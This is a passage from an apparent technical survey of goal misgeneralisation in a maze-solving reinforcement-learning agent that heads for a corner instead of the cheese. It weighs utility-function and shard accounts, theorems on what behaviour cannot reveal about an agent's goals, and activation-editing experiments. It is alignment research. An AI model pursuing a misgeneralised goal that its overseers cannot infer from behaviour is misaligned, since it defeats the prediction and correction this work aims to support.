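Suppose that in two mazes the cheese is six steps from the decision square and the corner is twelve. In the first maze, the corridor to the cheese is straight, so the cheese is also six squares away in a straight line. In the second, the corridor doubles back, and the cheese is only two squares away in a straight line, behind a wall. The two-goal agent should choose the cheese equally often in both mazes. If the mouse chose it more often in the second, this account would be wrong.

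Grietzer and Turner use this argument against simple utility functions. Its strength depends on the evidence for the straight-line effect. That effect disappeared from the accuracy figures in their second batch of mazes and was hard to isolate by editing, so the distance between the decision square and the cheese is only a mild reason to reject the two-goal account.

Even a firmly established straight-line effect would not rule out fixed goals, because the argument assumes that the agent estimates path lengths accurately. A network that estimated them partly from the straight-line distance to the cheese would show the same effect with fixed goals. This is plausible, since one of the authors says in the comments that searching for a path is awkward for this type of network. Offering the mouse two pieces of cheese at the ends of different branches might show how well it compares path lengths,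 although having two pieces would also be new to it.

The distance from the cheese to the corner is a much bigger problem for the two-goal account. Under that account, the cheese is not worth less for being far from the corner, yet this distance has the largest effect in the three-feature regression. Leaving q out of the regression can't explain the effect. Mazes with cheese far from the corner probably tend to have decision squares far from the corner too, and under the two-goal account this should make the cheese more attractive. When Grietzer and Turner added the path length from the cheese to the corner, which fixes q once p is known, the coefficient for the straight-line distance between them went from −1.405 to −2.181. Misjudged path lengths could perhaps produce some of the straight-line distance's effect, but it is hard to see how they could produce all of it.

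The training discount is also too mild to explain why path length matters. With γ = 0.999, twenty extra steps reduce a goal's value by only 2%. If the mouse were weighing two goals, path length would change its choice only if the cheese and the corner had almost exactly the same value, or if the mouse discounted much more steeply than in training.

### Shards and richer utility functions

Grietzer and Turner suspect that the separate tendencies of shard theory describe the policy better. One shard would pull the mouse towards the cheese, more strongly when the cheese is near the corner, and another would pull it towards the top right. This fits Mini and colleagues' view that the policy's goals depend on context.

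Grietzer and Turner tentatively offer two reasons. They weakly suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, in which case no fixed utility function would fit. If the priorities do not change, they think the utility function that fits would be an odd mixture of distances, which would be easier to state and understand as a set of shards.

They also concede that a clever utility function might work, and suggest one in which the agent receives some value on every turn, with more value closer to the top right, and a fixed amount for the cheese. The agent discounts the future and does not know that taking the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would treat the cheese as a detour on its way to the corner, and would lose less value on a detour that stayed near the corner. This could explain both well-supported effects.

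Whether it does depends on how the value falls with distance. Suppose the cheese is at the end of a five-step side branch, so that fetching it delays the mouse's arrival at the corner by ten turns, and ignore discounting. Let the value per turn be 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance from the corner in squares. If the branch is about 4 squares from the corner, the mouse gets about 0.2 per turn there instead of the 1 it would get at the corner, so the detour reduces its total by about 8.0. If the branch is about 20 squares away, the reduction is about 9.5. Moving the cheese those 16 squares changes the reduction by about as much as adding one step to the branch, which does not fit a policy that distance from the corner influences most strongly.

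If the value instead falls steadily, as 1 − d / 34, the losses from the two detours are 1.2 and 5.9. This version fits the general pattern much better. Grietzer and Turner doubted that functions of this kind would match the data in detail, but said the functions deserved a fair test. Judging by this calculation, the test should cover several versions, with a penalty for each extra adjustable parameter.

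The shard account needs the same constraints, because it can fit any behaviour if the strength of each shard can depend on any feature of the maze. Grietzer and Turner do not claim that a utility function is impossible in principle, and some reward function will always fit a policy if the analyst allows it to be strange enough. The dispute is over which description better predicts behaviour in new mazes, relative to its size.

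MacDermott and colleagues' score could measure the difference. Suppose the mouse takes the cheese 90% of the time in half of the mazes, where the cheese is near the corner, and 20% of the time in the other half. A model with one fixed preference for cheese over the corner predicts the average, 55%, and scores 0.005 per choice. A model that lets the preference depend on the cheese's distance from the corner scores 0.28. The gap would show that context matters. The two-goal model, the richer utility function and the shard account could then be compared on how well they explain it, using mazes not used to fit any of them.

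### Whether better agents look more like goal-seekers

A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post argued that the maze network was too weak to support conclusions about more capable agents. The commenter predicted that, as performance improves, describing the system as a cheese-finder will become simpler and more accurate than describing it in terms of shards. They expected this to happen at or below human-level ability, and not only in mazes.

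One author disagreed and offered to bet on it. The network reached the cheese in almost every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer, so the full-size network did not seem too small for the task. Mini had trained other networks that behaved similarly. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region sometimes went to the corner.

They then discussed training DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy, on the same levels. The commenter would have bet at even odds that the resulting agent would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, against 69% for the original network, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in over 99%. The author would have been somewhat surprised by 90% and very surprised by 99%. In that discussion, neither reported running the experiment.

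A high success rate would support the commenter's forecast but would not settle the broader question, because an agent with one dominant cheese shard would also find the cheese nearly every time. The author added that an agent made of shards can still choose actions by their expected consequences. Such an agent lacks a single objective that stays fixed across situations, and success in mazes where one tendency always dominates is poor evidence of whether an agent has one.

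The commenter also predicted that a small change in training, such as placing the cheese in the bottom-right corner as well, would produce a pure cheese-finder. The author expected many small changes to fail, but agreed that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares might come closer. Later experiments in simpler mazes support the commenter's prediction, since agents usually learned to find the cheese once about a tenth of their training levels had it in random places. However, these experiments tested the effect of more varied training rather than of a more capable agent.

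### Preferences along the route

Choices at decision squares cannot test Grietzer and Turner's main suspicion, that the mouse's priorities change as it moves, because they record only one choice from one location in each maze. If the mouse favours the cheese when the cheese is close, the layout of the maze might fix its priorities for the whole episode, or they might shift with every step. Either can produce the same choice at the decision square.

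The test has to compare several squares in the same maze. Arrow plots contain the necessary information, because they cover every square the mouse could occupy. For an agent with two fixed goals, the prediction is exact. Once the mouse has gone i steps from the decision square towards the corner, the corner is i steps nearer and the cheese i steps farther away, so the logarithm of the ratio between their discounted values has moved in the corner's favour by

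2i × ln(1 / γ)

The preference for the corner should grow by the same amount with each step. The agent should never turn back halfway.

A suitable maze would have a corridor to the corner that passes close to the cheese, with a wall separating the corridor from the cheese. If a short straight-line distance makes the cheese more attractive, the mouse's preference for the corner should weaken beside that wall, even though the path back to the cheese is getting longer. This would also test the straight-line effect more cleanly than comparing two mazes, because only the mouse's position changes.

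If the effect were strong enough, the arrows on two neighbouring squares would point at each other. Since the policy has no memory, the mouse would step back and forth between them until a random action broke the cycle. An agent that valued only the cheese and the corner would gain nothing by doing this. In some mazes the mouse reaches neither place, but it might be stuck for other reasons. Removing the cheese would help to distinguish these explanations, because any back-and-forth movement caused by the cheese should then stop.

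Facing arrows would not rule out every fixed utility function. An agent that earns value each turn for being near the top right might hover in a dead end close to the corner if every route onwards first led away from the corner. But it would have no such reason to stop beside the cheese in the middle of a corridor that leads steadily nearer to the corner. A researcher could generate many mazes with such a corridor, measure the action probabilities along it, and check whether the preference for the corner grows at every step or dips beside the wall.

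## What behaviour cannot determine, in theory

Even if a researcher measured the mouse's action probabilities on every square of a thousand mazes, many different reward functions would fit the data. The data also might not determine how the mouse would behave in a new kind of maze. Several theorems describe how much behaviour leaves undetermined and what else an observer would need to know.

### Many rewards for one policy

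A reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal, and so does any other constant reward in a task that never ends. If the mouse received 1 at every step, its discounted total would be 1 / (1 − 0.999), or 1,000, whatever it did. A nonzero constant does make a difference if the mouse can end the episode by reaching the cheese. A mouse that loses 1 at every step should then take the shortest path to the cheese to stop the losses. A mouse that earns 10 for the cheese would take the same path, although the first mouse's reward never depends directly on cheese.

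Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a much larger family of equivalent rewards. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero for states that end the episode. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it. Along any route, the potential of each intermediate state enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every route. The routes therefore keep their ranking, and the optimal policies stay the same.

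The new reward can look very different from the old one. Take a maze in which the mouse starts 20 steps from the corner, and let the potential of a square be 20 minus its number of steps to the corner. The mouse now earns about 1 for each step towards the corner and loses about 1 for each step away. If it takes the cheese from a square with a potential of 17, that last step earns 10 − 17 = −7. Fetching the cheese is still optimal, although anyone who read this reward function would think that the mouse liked the corner and disliked cheese. Avoiding the cheese loses more reward, because a mouse that sits in the corner forever loses 0.02 at every step, and at this discount rate those losses add up to 20, the corner's entire potential.

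Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

An imperfect agent can reveal more about its reward than a perfect one, because how often it makes a mistake shows how much reward the mistake loses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact result for an agent that chooses better actions exponentially more often. If the discount and the level of randomness are fixed, two rewards produce the same policy only if they differ by potential-based shaping and by redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Each move in the maze has only one outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible moves, such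 as walking through a wall.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity matters only if the remaining candidate reward functions give different answers in the intended use. Shaping is harmless for prediction because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment, including a maze with redrawn walls. It misleads only someone who reads the reward as a list of what the agent likes. Rewards for impossible moves are more troublesome. A reward function that gives 1,000 for walking through a particular wall fits the mouse's behaviour perfectly while the wall is solid, but no longer fits if someone opens a door there.

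### Preferences and errors

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which maps each reward to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

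Any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. In particular, three odd pairs always fit:

- a planner that ignores its reward and always returns π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes whichever action earns the most at once, with a reward of 1 for the actions in π and 0 for all others
- a planner that takes whichever action earns the least at once, with the negative of that reward

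Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these contrived pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any such program into a description of π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each odd pair can be described by a program for π plus a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum length. The argument assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not single out the sensible explanation either.

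Simplicity also cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. A mouse that wants cheese and plans well behaves the same as a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses the worst plan for avoiding it. The second description needs only two extra minus signs. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score has the same problem, since reversing the signs of both the utility and β leaves every prediction unchanged. Analysts choose the positive β because they assume that agents tend to get what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative" and argue that it cannot be inferred from observation alone.

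They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complicated than the odd pairs, because it must specify the size of every bias. Their evidence is mostly about people, and the conjecture is less clearly true of a maze network. The result about opposite rewards holds for any policy.

The result matters for goal misgeneralisation because that concept depends on distinguishing a wrong goal from a failure of skill. A mouse that walks past the cheese to the corner could be pursuing the corner well or the cheese badly. Researchers prefer the first description because it is strange to call a planner incompetent when it navigates every corridor on the way to the wrong place. That judgement is reasonable, but more rollouts would not prove it, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The rival pairs predict the same behaviour and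 differ only in what the agent would do if it planned better and what would count as helping it.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. We could tell which by reading the procedure in her head, if we knew what its symbols stood for. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if we assumed something about how she reasons.

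### World models and predictability

An observer may care less about what an agent wants than about what it will do after its surroundings change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an observer can predict this from the agent's past behaviour. They assume that the agent acts as if it consulted a world model, a structural causal model of its surroundings, and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model, but they make no claim about how it computes its decisions.

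They also assume that the agent is grounded. This means that for every decision d, its world model gives the right probabilities for everything that can follow in the familiar environment:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

Here V stands for all the variables, P_d for their true probabilities when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the agent's model. Grounding covers only the effects of the agent's own decisions, so it does not guarantee that the model is right about what would happen if someone else changed another variable.

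Several world models usually satisfy these conditions, and the optimal decision after a change may differ between them. The agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be suboptimal under all of them. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Theorem 1 covers a change that sets some variables to the values z, when the agent also observes a context c. Utility Y lies between 0 and 1. For each decision d, the observer needs three quantities from the record:

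- r_d, the share of cases in which c and z both occurred
- g_d, which is r_d multiplied by E_d(Y | c, z), the average utility in those cases
- u_d, the share of cases in which the variables did not have the values z

An observer can rule out decision d′ exactly when some other decision d satisfies

g_d / (r_d + u_d) > (g_d′ + u_d′) / (r_d′ + u_d′)

The left-hand side is the lowest utility the agent could expect from d after the change, and the right-hand side is the highest it could expect from d′. If the left-hand side is greater, d has higher expected utility than d′ under every admissible world model.

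The condition is easier to follow without a context, when both denominators equal 1:

g_d > g_d′ + u_d′

In some past cases the variables already had the values z. Forcing them to z would have changed nothing, so the observer knows the outcomes. In the other cases, the observer doesn't know what the outcome would have been after the change. In the theorem, these cases count as complete failures for d and complete successes for d′.

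Suppose z occurs naturally in a share q of cases, whichever decision the agent takes. The condition then becomes

q × [E_d(Y | z) − E_d′(Y | z)] > 1 − q

The difference in brackets cannot exceed 1, so an observer can rule out a decision only if the new situation made up more than half of the old cases. A lead of just over 11 percentage points in success rate is enough when q is 0.9, but the lead has to exceed 67 points when q is 0.6.

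For the maze mouse, let z be a cheese position outside the top-right region. Such a position never occurred in training, so q is zero, and every decision has a worst case of 0 and a best case of 1. Under these assumptions, the mouse's behaviour in training, however successful, rules out nothing about where it goes when the cheese is outside that region.

### Two world models for one medical record

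Bellot and colleagues give an example of an AI that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The outcome depends on the treatment, on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1, and on a hidden trait that divides patients into five equally common types. The AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1.

The table shows the outcomes in the familiar environment and in two world models with Z fixed at 1. Each pair of numbers gives the result of treatment A, then of treatment B.

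| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcomes | Z fixed at 1, first model | Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the usual outcomes exactly, so the AI could be grounded with either. In the familiar environment, it would choose B with either model, because B succeeds 60% of the time and A 40%. Once the drug fixes Z at 1, A scores 0.2 and B 0.8 under the first model, while A scores 0.8 and B 0.4 under the second, so the AI would choose B with the first model and A with the second.

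In the old records, only patients of types 1 and 4 had Z = 1. The other 60% of patients never did, and the two models disagree only about them. Among the patients whose Z was already 1, treatment B always worked and treatment A worked half the time, so even a careful observer could easily make the mistake of predicting that the AI will choose B for everyone on the drug.

The theorem gives the lowest value that B's advantage over A can take in any grounded model. B succeeded with Z = 1 in 40% of cases, and A failed with Z = 1 in 20%, so the bound is

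0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

In the second model, B's advantage is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which equals the bound, so the bound cannot be tightened. A's advantage over B can be as low as 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. It is −0.6 in the first model and would be −0.8 if treatment B also worked for type 2. Neither bound is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Because Z was 1 in only 40% of cases, this would be true whatever the outcomes were.

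*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes "seeing" from "doing". For blood pressure, the medical record contains only "seeing". The grass-and-sand agents are a practical example of the same gap.

Observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds, provided that the agent is grounded in those environments too. Vaguer information about the change widens them. If the observer and the AI know only that something about Z will change, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. If they also know that Z will be 1 for 90% of an older group of patients, then among patients with Z = 1 the lower limit is −0.55 on the advantage of B and −1 on the advantage of A.

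### What competent behaviour reveals

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision and is told how its environment has changed. Suppose the agent responds optimally to every local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the values of the others, and to every random mixture of these. For almost all such problems, an observer who knows the agent's utility function can recover the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to its shortfall.

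The observer looks for points where the agent switches from one choice to another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the method with two treatments and a hidden variable that determines which one works. In an invented version, the first treatment cures half of all patients, and the second cures only patients with a hidden trait, at an unknown rate p. The observer gives the trait to a share α of patients and raises α until the agent switches to the second treatment. At that point αp = 0.5, so if the switch comes at α = 0.625, the agent is acting as if p were 0.8.

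Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps and can be given different goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An algorithm can then estimate the probability P of any outcome of any action from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

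√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an outcome with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for sequences of 50 sub-goals and 0.03 for sequences of 500. Even for an agent with δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.10 for sequences of 500 sub-goals.

The algorithm offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. For example, an observer could ask the agent to try a faulty door 100 times and either open it at least k times or open it fewer than k times. If a capable agent switches from the first goal to the second when k is about 70, the observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, an observer cannot use its policy to put a useful limit on any such probability, even if the policy is optimal.

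They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell with n at about the rate the theorem predicts. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) treats uneven ability more formally, giving a separate guarantee for each transition based on the agent's competence at goals that depend on that transition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act at random.

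### Why the results are compatible

Bellot and colleagues try to predict what an agent will do after a change that the observer has not seen it face. Richens and Everitt take the agent's responses to all such changes as given, and also assume that those responses are good.

In the medical example, suppose the first model is true. An AI that holds the second model will choose treatment A for patients on the drug and succeed 20% of the time instead of 80%. It does as well as possible in the familiar environment but not after the change, so it fails Richens and Everitt's condition. An observer could tell which model the AI holds by seeing its choice after the change, or could rule out the second model by knowing in advance that the AI would choose well. The old records don't contain either piece of information.

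The theorems also differ in what the observer knows at the start. Richens and colleagues recover the environment from the policy and its goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning recovers the goal from the policy and the environment. Levine notes that behaviour cannot reveal both the goal and the world model without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The maze researchers already have the environment's source code but don't know the goal, so a theorem that recovers the maze's layout from the mouse's choices would add little to what they know.

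A policy with one fixed goal reveals much less about its environment than one that can pursue many. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single non-constant reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, whereas listing the result of every action in every state would take about 2,660 bits if each result is fixed.

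### Assumptions that small policies break

The maze mouse violates most of these conditions. It often misses the cheese and samples its actions, so it does not maximise the utility that researchers measure. Bellot and colleagues allow for imperfect choice by requiring d to be better than d′ by a margin λ instead of zero. This makes decisions harder to rule out, but still assumes that the agent avoids d′ whenever the gap is large enough.

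They treat a mistaken goal separately. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the good outcomes in the record. The lower limits on the advantages of B and A then become −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the AI's goal to the measured one, both limits are −1. In the maze, the limit for cheese outside the training region is −1 even if the observer knows the goal, because that situation never occurred in training.

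Grounding is also doubtful for a small network. It requires correct expectations about the effects of every action, including bad ones that a trained policy rarely takes. A network that only reacts to pictures may have no such expectations. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI whose probabilities are wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They estimate limits of −0.55 and −0.88 by trying random distributions. The exact worst cases are slightly lower, −0.6 and −0.9, because a random search is unlikely to hit the extremes.

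The theorems about predictability also require every action to have a positive probability in every situation, because otherwise the record will not show what each action leads to. A mouse that turns away from an open corridor once in 10,000 visits meets this condition but provides almost no data. A simulator solves this problem, because a researcher can override the mouse's choice and record what follows. To get missing data about other cheese positions, however, the researcher has to move the cheese, which means testing the mouse in the new situation instead of predicting what it will do there.

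If a policy lacks optimality or grounding, the positive conclusions may fail, because the policy may take a decision that the observer ruled out by assuming both. Dropping an assumption can only add to the world models and goals that fit the record, so it cannot make an unpredictable agent predictable, and the negative conclusions still hold. The observer needs other knowledge to narrow the possibilities. In the medical example, the bounds tighten if the observer knows that a measured variable accounts for the whole statistical link between blood pressure and outcome, apart from blood pressure's own effect.

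The recovery theorems do not apply to the mouse as they stand. Richens and Everitt exclude tasks in which a decision changes the environment, as every step in a maze does, although they expect their proof to extend to such tasks. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires an agent that can be given many goals, and nobody can instruct the mouse. Moving the cheese is the nearest equivalent, but it sets only one destination at a time, and the mouse often ignores the cheese. For any agent, the theorems also assume that an observer can get unlimited exact answers about its policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each one returned a single sampled action.

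## Checking behavioural explanations against the network's internals

When the mouse walks past the cheese to the corner, an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether the network failed to detect the cheese or detected it and steered the mouse to the corner anyway. Researchers can try to find out by reading and changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the picture and choosing an action.

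### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The maze network has 15 convolutional layers. Each produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel is roughly a map of the picture, with high values wherever a particular pattern occurs. Mini and colleagues examined the 128 channels at a point about halfway through the network. Each is a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 32,768 activations in total. In 11 of these channels, a patch of positive values followed the cheese when the team moved it. They picked the channels by eye, so others may carry the same information less visibly.

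A channel could track the cheese without affecting the mouse's actions. To test this, the team ran the network on one maze while replacing the values of the 11 channels with their values from a second maze, a method called resampling. If the channels affect actions only through the cheese position they encode, resampling should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should tend to act as if it were where it is in the second maze.

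Over 200 mazes, resampling from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information. Even moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the action, which may explain why the 40% isn't higher. The new position might be on the same branch as the old one, or the mouse might have been going to the corner anyway.

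A second measurement gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, then did the same for 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As Mini and colleagues expected, the position of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others. But if the channels carried only the cheese's position, none of the change should remain when the cheese stays in the same place, and 70% of it does. They suggest that they may have selected channels that strongly affect actions in general.

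The average also gives little weight to the squares that matter most. In a maze with 100 open squares, a complete reversal at the decision square alone would change the average by only one percentage point. A more useful average would weight each square by how often the mouse visits it.

### Editing the channels and moving the cheese

The team also tried to steer the mouse towards a chosen square by setting the single corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the chosen square, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

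To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted every square in turn and calculated the normalised path probability. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because the measure is an average per step, the difference compounds over a route. On a ten-step route with exactly these values, the chance of walking straight to the target would be about 1.3% with channel 55 edited and 2.6% with all 11 edited.

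Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. This is plausible, since the other 117 channels still indicate that the maze has no cheese. But the edits were also crude, which may explain part of the gap. One activation covers an area more than one and a half maze squares wide, so an edit cannot always pick out a single square. The team also tuned the value of +5.5 by hand on one maze, and it may not resemble the activation that real cheese produces.

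A fairer comparison would copy the 11 channels from a run on the same maze with cheese on the target square. Any remaining gap would then have to come from the rest of the network.

These edits also test the regression's path-distance effect. In 100 mazes, the mouse was less likely to go to an edited location the farther that location was from the route to the corner. Because the mazes have no loops, this distance is the number of steps from the decision square to the edited location, which is how the regression measured distance to the cheese.

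The team used the same edit strength at every location, so the decline cannot come from a failure to detect distant cheese. Something later in the network, or a competing signal, must make distant targets less attractive or harder to reach. But distant targets also tend to lie behind more junctions, which alone could lower the path probability. Even the unedited policy was less likely to go to distant squares, and editing raised the probability at every distance.

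An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may carry the same information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports such a result for a much larger model. The researchers copied in activations from runs in which either the agent or its goal was in a different place. Copying one of three chosen layers never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers always did. The three layers may still matter to the decision. Copying every layer is close to replacing the input, so its effect is little evidence of where in the network the decision takes place.

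### Knowing where the cheese is and seeking it

The reader who questioned the phrase "cheese-seeking motivation" thought channel 55 might only encode where the cheese is. Most of the evidence supports this reading, including an experiment by Mini and colleagues. They ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

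Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square, often by as much as hiding the cheese did. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which suggests that the vector does not encode a general desire for cheese. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, which would make sense if the network had already registered the cheese.

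Information about the cheese's position is also available very early in such networks. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) used linear probes to test a different network trained on the same maze game. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations. The researchers trained probes on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 without cheese. After the first convolution, the probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed cheese and false alarms, was 99.88%. Cheese is visible in the input image, so a network can carry its position through many layers regardless of how it later uses that information, if at all.

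One of the maze researchers replied to the reader that channels such as 42 and 88 encode the cheese's position, but seem to start computations that promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42 did affect a smaller part of the maze than the same edit to channel 55. If the researcher is right, the mouse's tendency to seek cheese depends on how later layers use these channels, and changing a channel's values mostly changes the mouse's target.

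Finding the tendency itself would require an edit that makes the mouse more or less attracted to cheese wherever the cheese is. The team came closer to this with the mouse's tendency to head for the top-right corner. They modified a maze so that its open squares extended farther towards that corner, and took the difference in activations between the modified maze and the original. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so.

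Adding this vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. This result fits the shard account's separate tendencies and a fixed trade-off between two goals equally well.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find goals in an agent with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes given only the raw observations did just as well. Steering the agent with the probes' directions also failed.

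The researcher had more success with the agent's weights. They trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, then transplanted the most useful weight changes into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copies. This shows that a small change to the network can make the agent pursue something new. It is weaker evidence that the original agent stored its goals in those weights, because the transplanted weights got their values from training on the new reward.

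### A signal that confuses the cheese with the corner

Another researcher used the team's tools to look for the point where the maze network goes wrong. They built two mazes that differed by one wall, so the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and compared the network's activations. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was much more active when the path led up. Tests on random mazes showed the same pattern when the cheese was in the top-right region used in training. If the channel's total activation was above 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up.

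With the cheese elsewhere, the signal was much less reliable. At decision squares where channel 121 was highly active, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time but usually missed the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for steps to the right. When it was highly active, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, both in training-like mazes and in other mazes. The cheese was to the right in 98% of cases in the training-like mazes but only 33% in the others, where the corner was to the right in the remaining 67%.

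The final layers therefore seem to process the signal the same way in both kinds of maze. The mistake happens before the signal reaches them, which the mouse's behaviour could not have shown. The study doesn't explain why the signal comes to favour the corner. The comparison is also imperfect because decision squares in training-like mazes tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner.

The researcher then set channel 121 to zero and ran the original and edited policies on 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mazes were 15 × 15 because the mouse rarely finds cheese in that corner of the largest mazes.

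| | Original policy found the cheese | Original policy missed the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Edited policy found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited policy missed the cheese | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The success rate rose from 40% to 52%. The four published figures add up to 98%, probably because of a small misprint that is unlikely to affect the conclusion. Random action choices would produce some disagreement between the policies even without an edit, but they would not favour the edited policy by more than four to one.

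The result is good evidence that activity in channel 121 makes the mouse go up, but weaker evidence that the researcher had repaired the cause of goal misgeneralisation. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and seldom needs to go up to reach cheese in the bottom-right corner, so weakening any tendency to go up should help. If the cheese were up and the corner to the right, the same edit would probably make the mouse miss more cheese. Testing both kinds of maze would show whether removing the channel ever helps the mouse distinguish the cheese from the corner.

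The study also found that channel 121 was less likely to indicate the path to the cheese when the cheese was farther from the top-right corner. This matches the regression, in which the distance from the cheese to the corner had the strongest effect. The two results are not fully independent evidence, because the mouse nearly always follows the signal when it is strong, so measuring the signal is close to measuring the mouse's choice again.

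Channel 121 comes before the network's fully connected layers, so those layers cannot be the only source of the effect. The study looked at channels one at a time, but the information is spread across many of them. In one of the two original mazes, setting 16 important channels to zero changed the policy considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

### The order of keys in Heist

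*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a 2026 write-up of a master's thesis, extended this work to Heist, another Procgen game. The agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. The network has five convolutional layers and trained for about 800 million steps.

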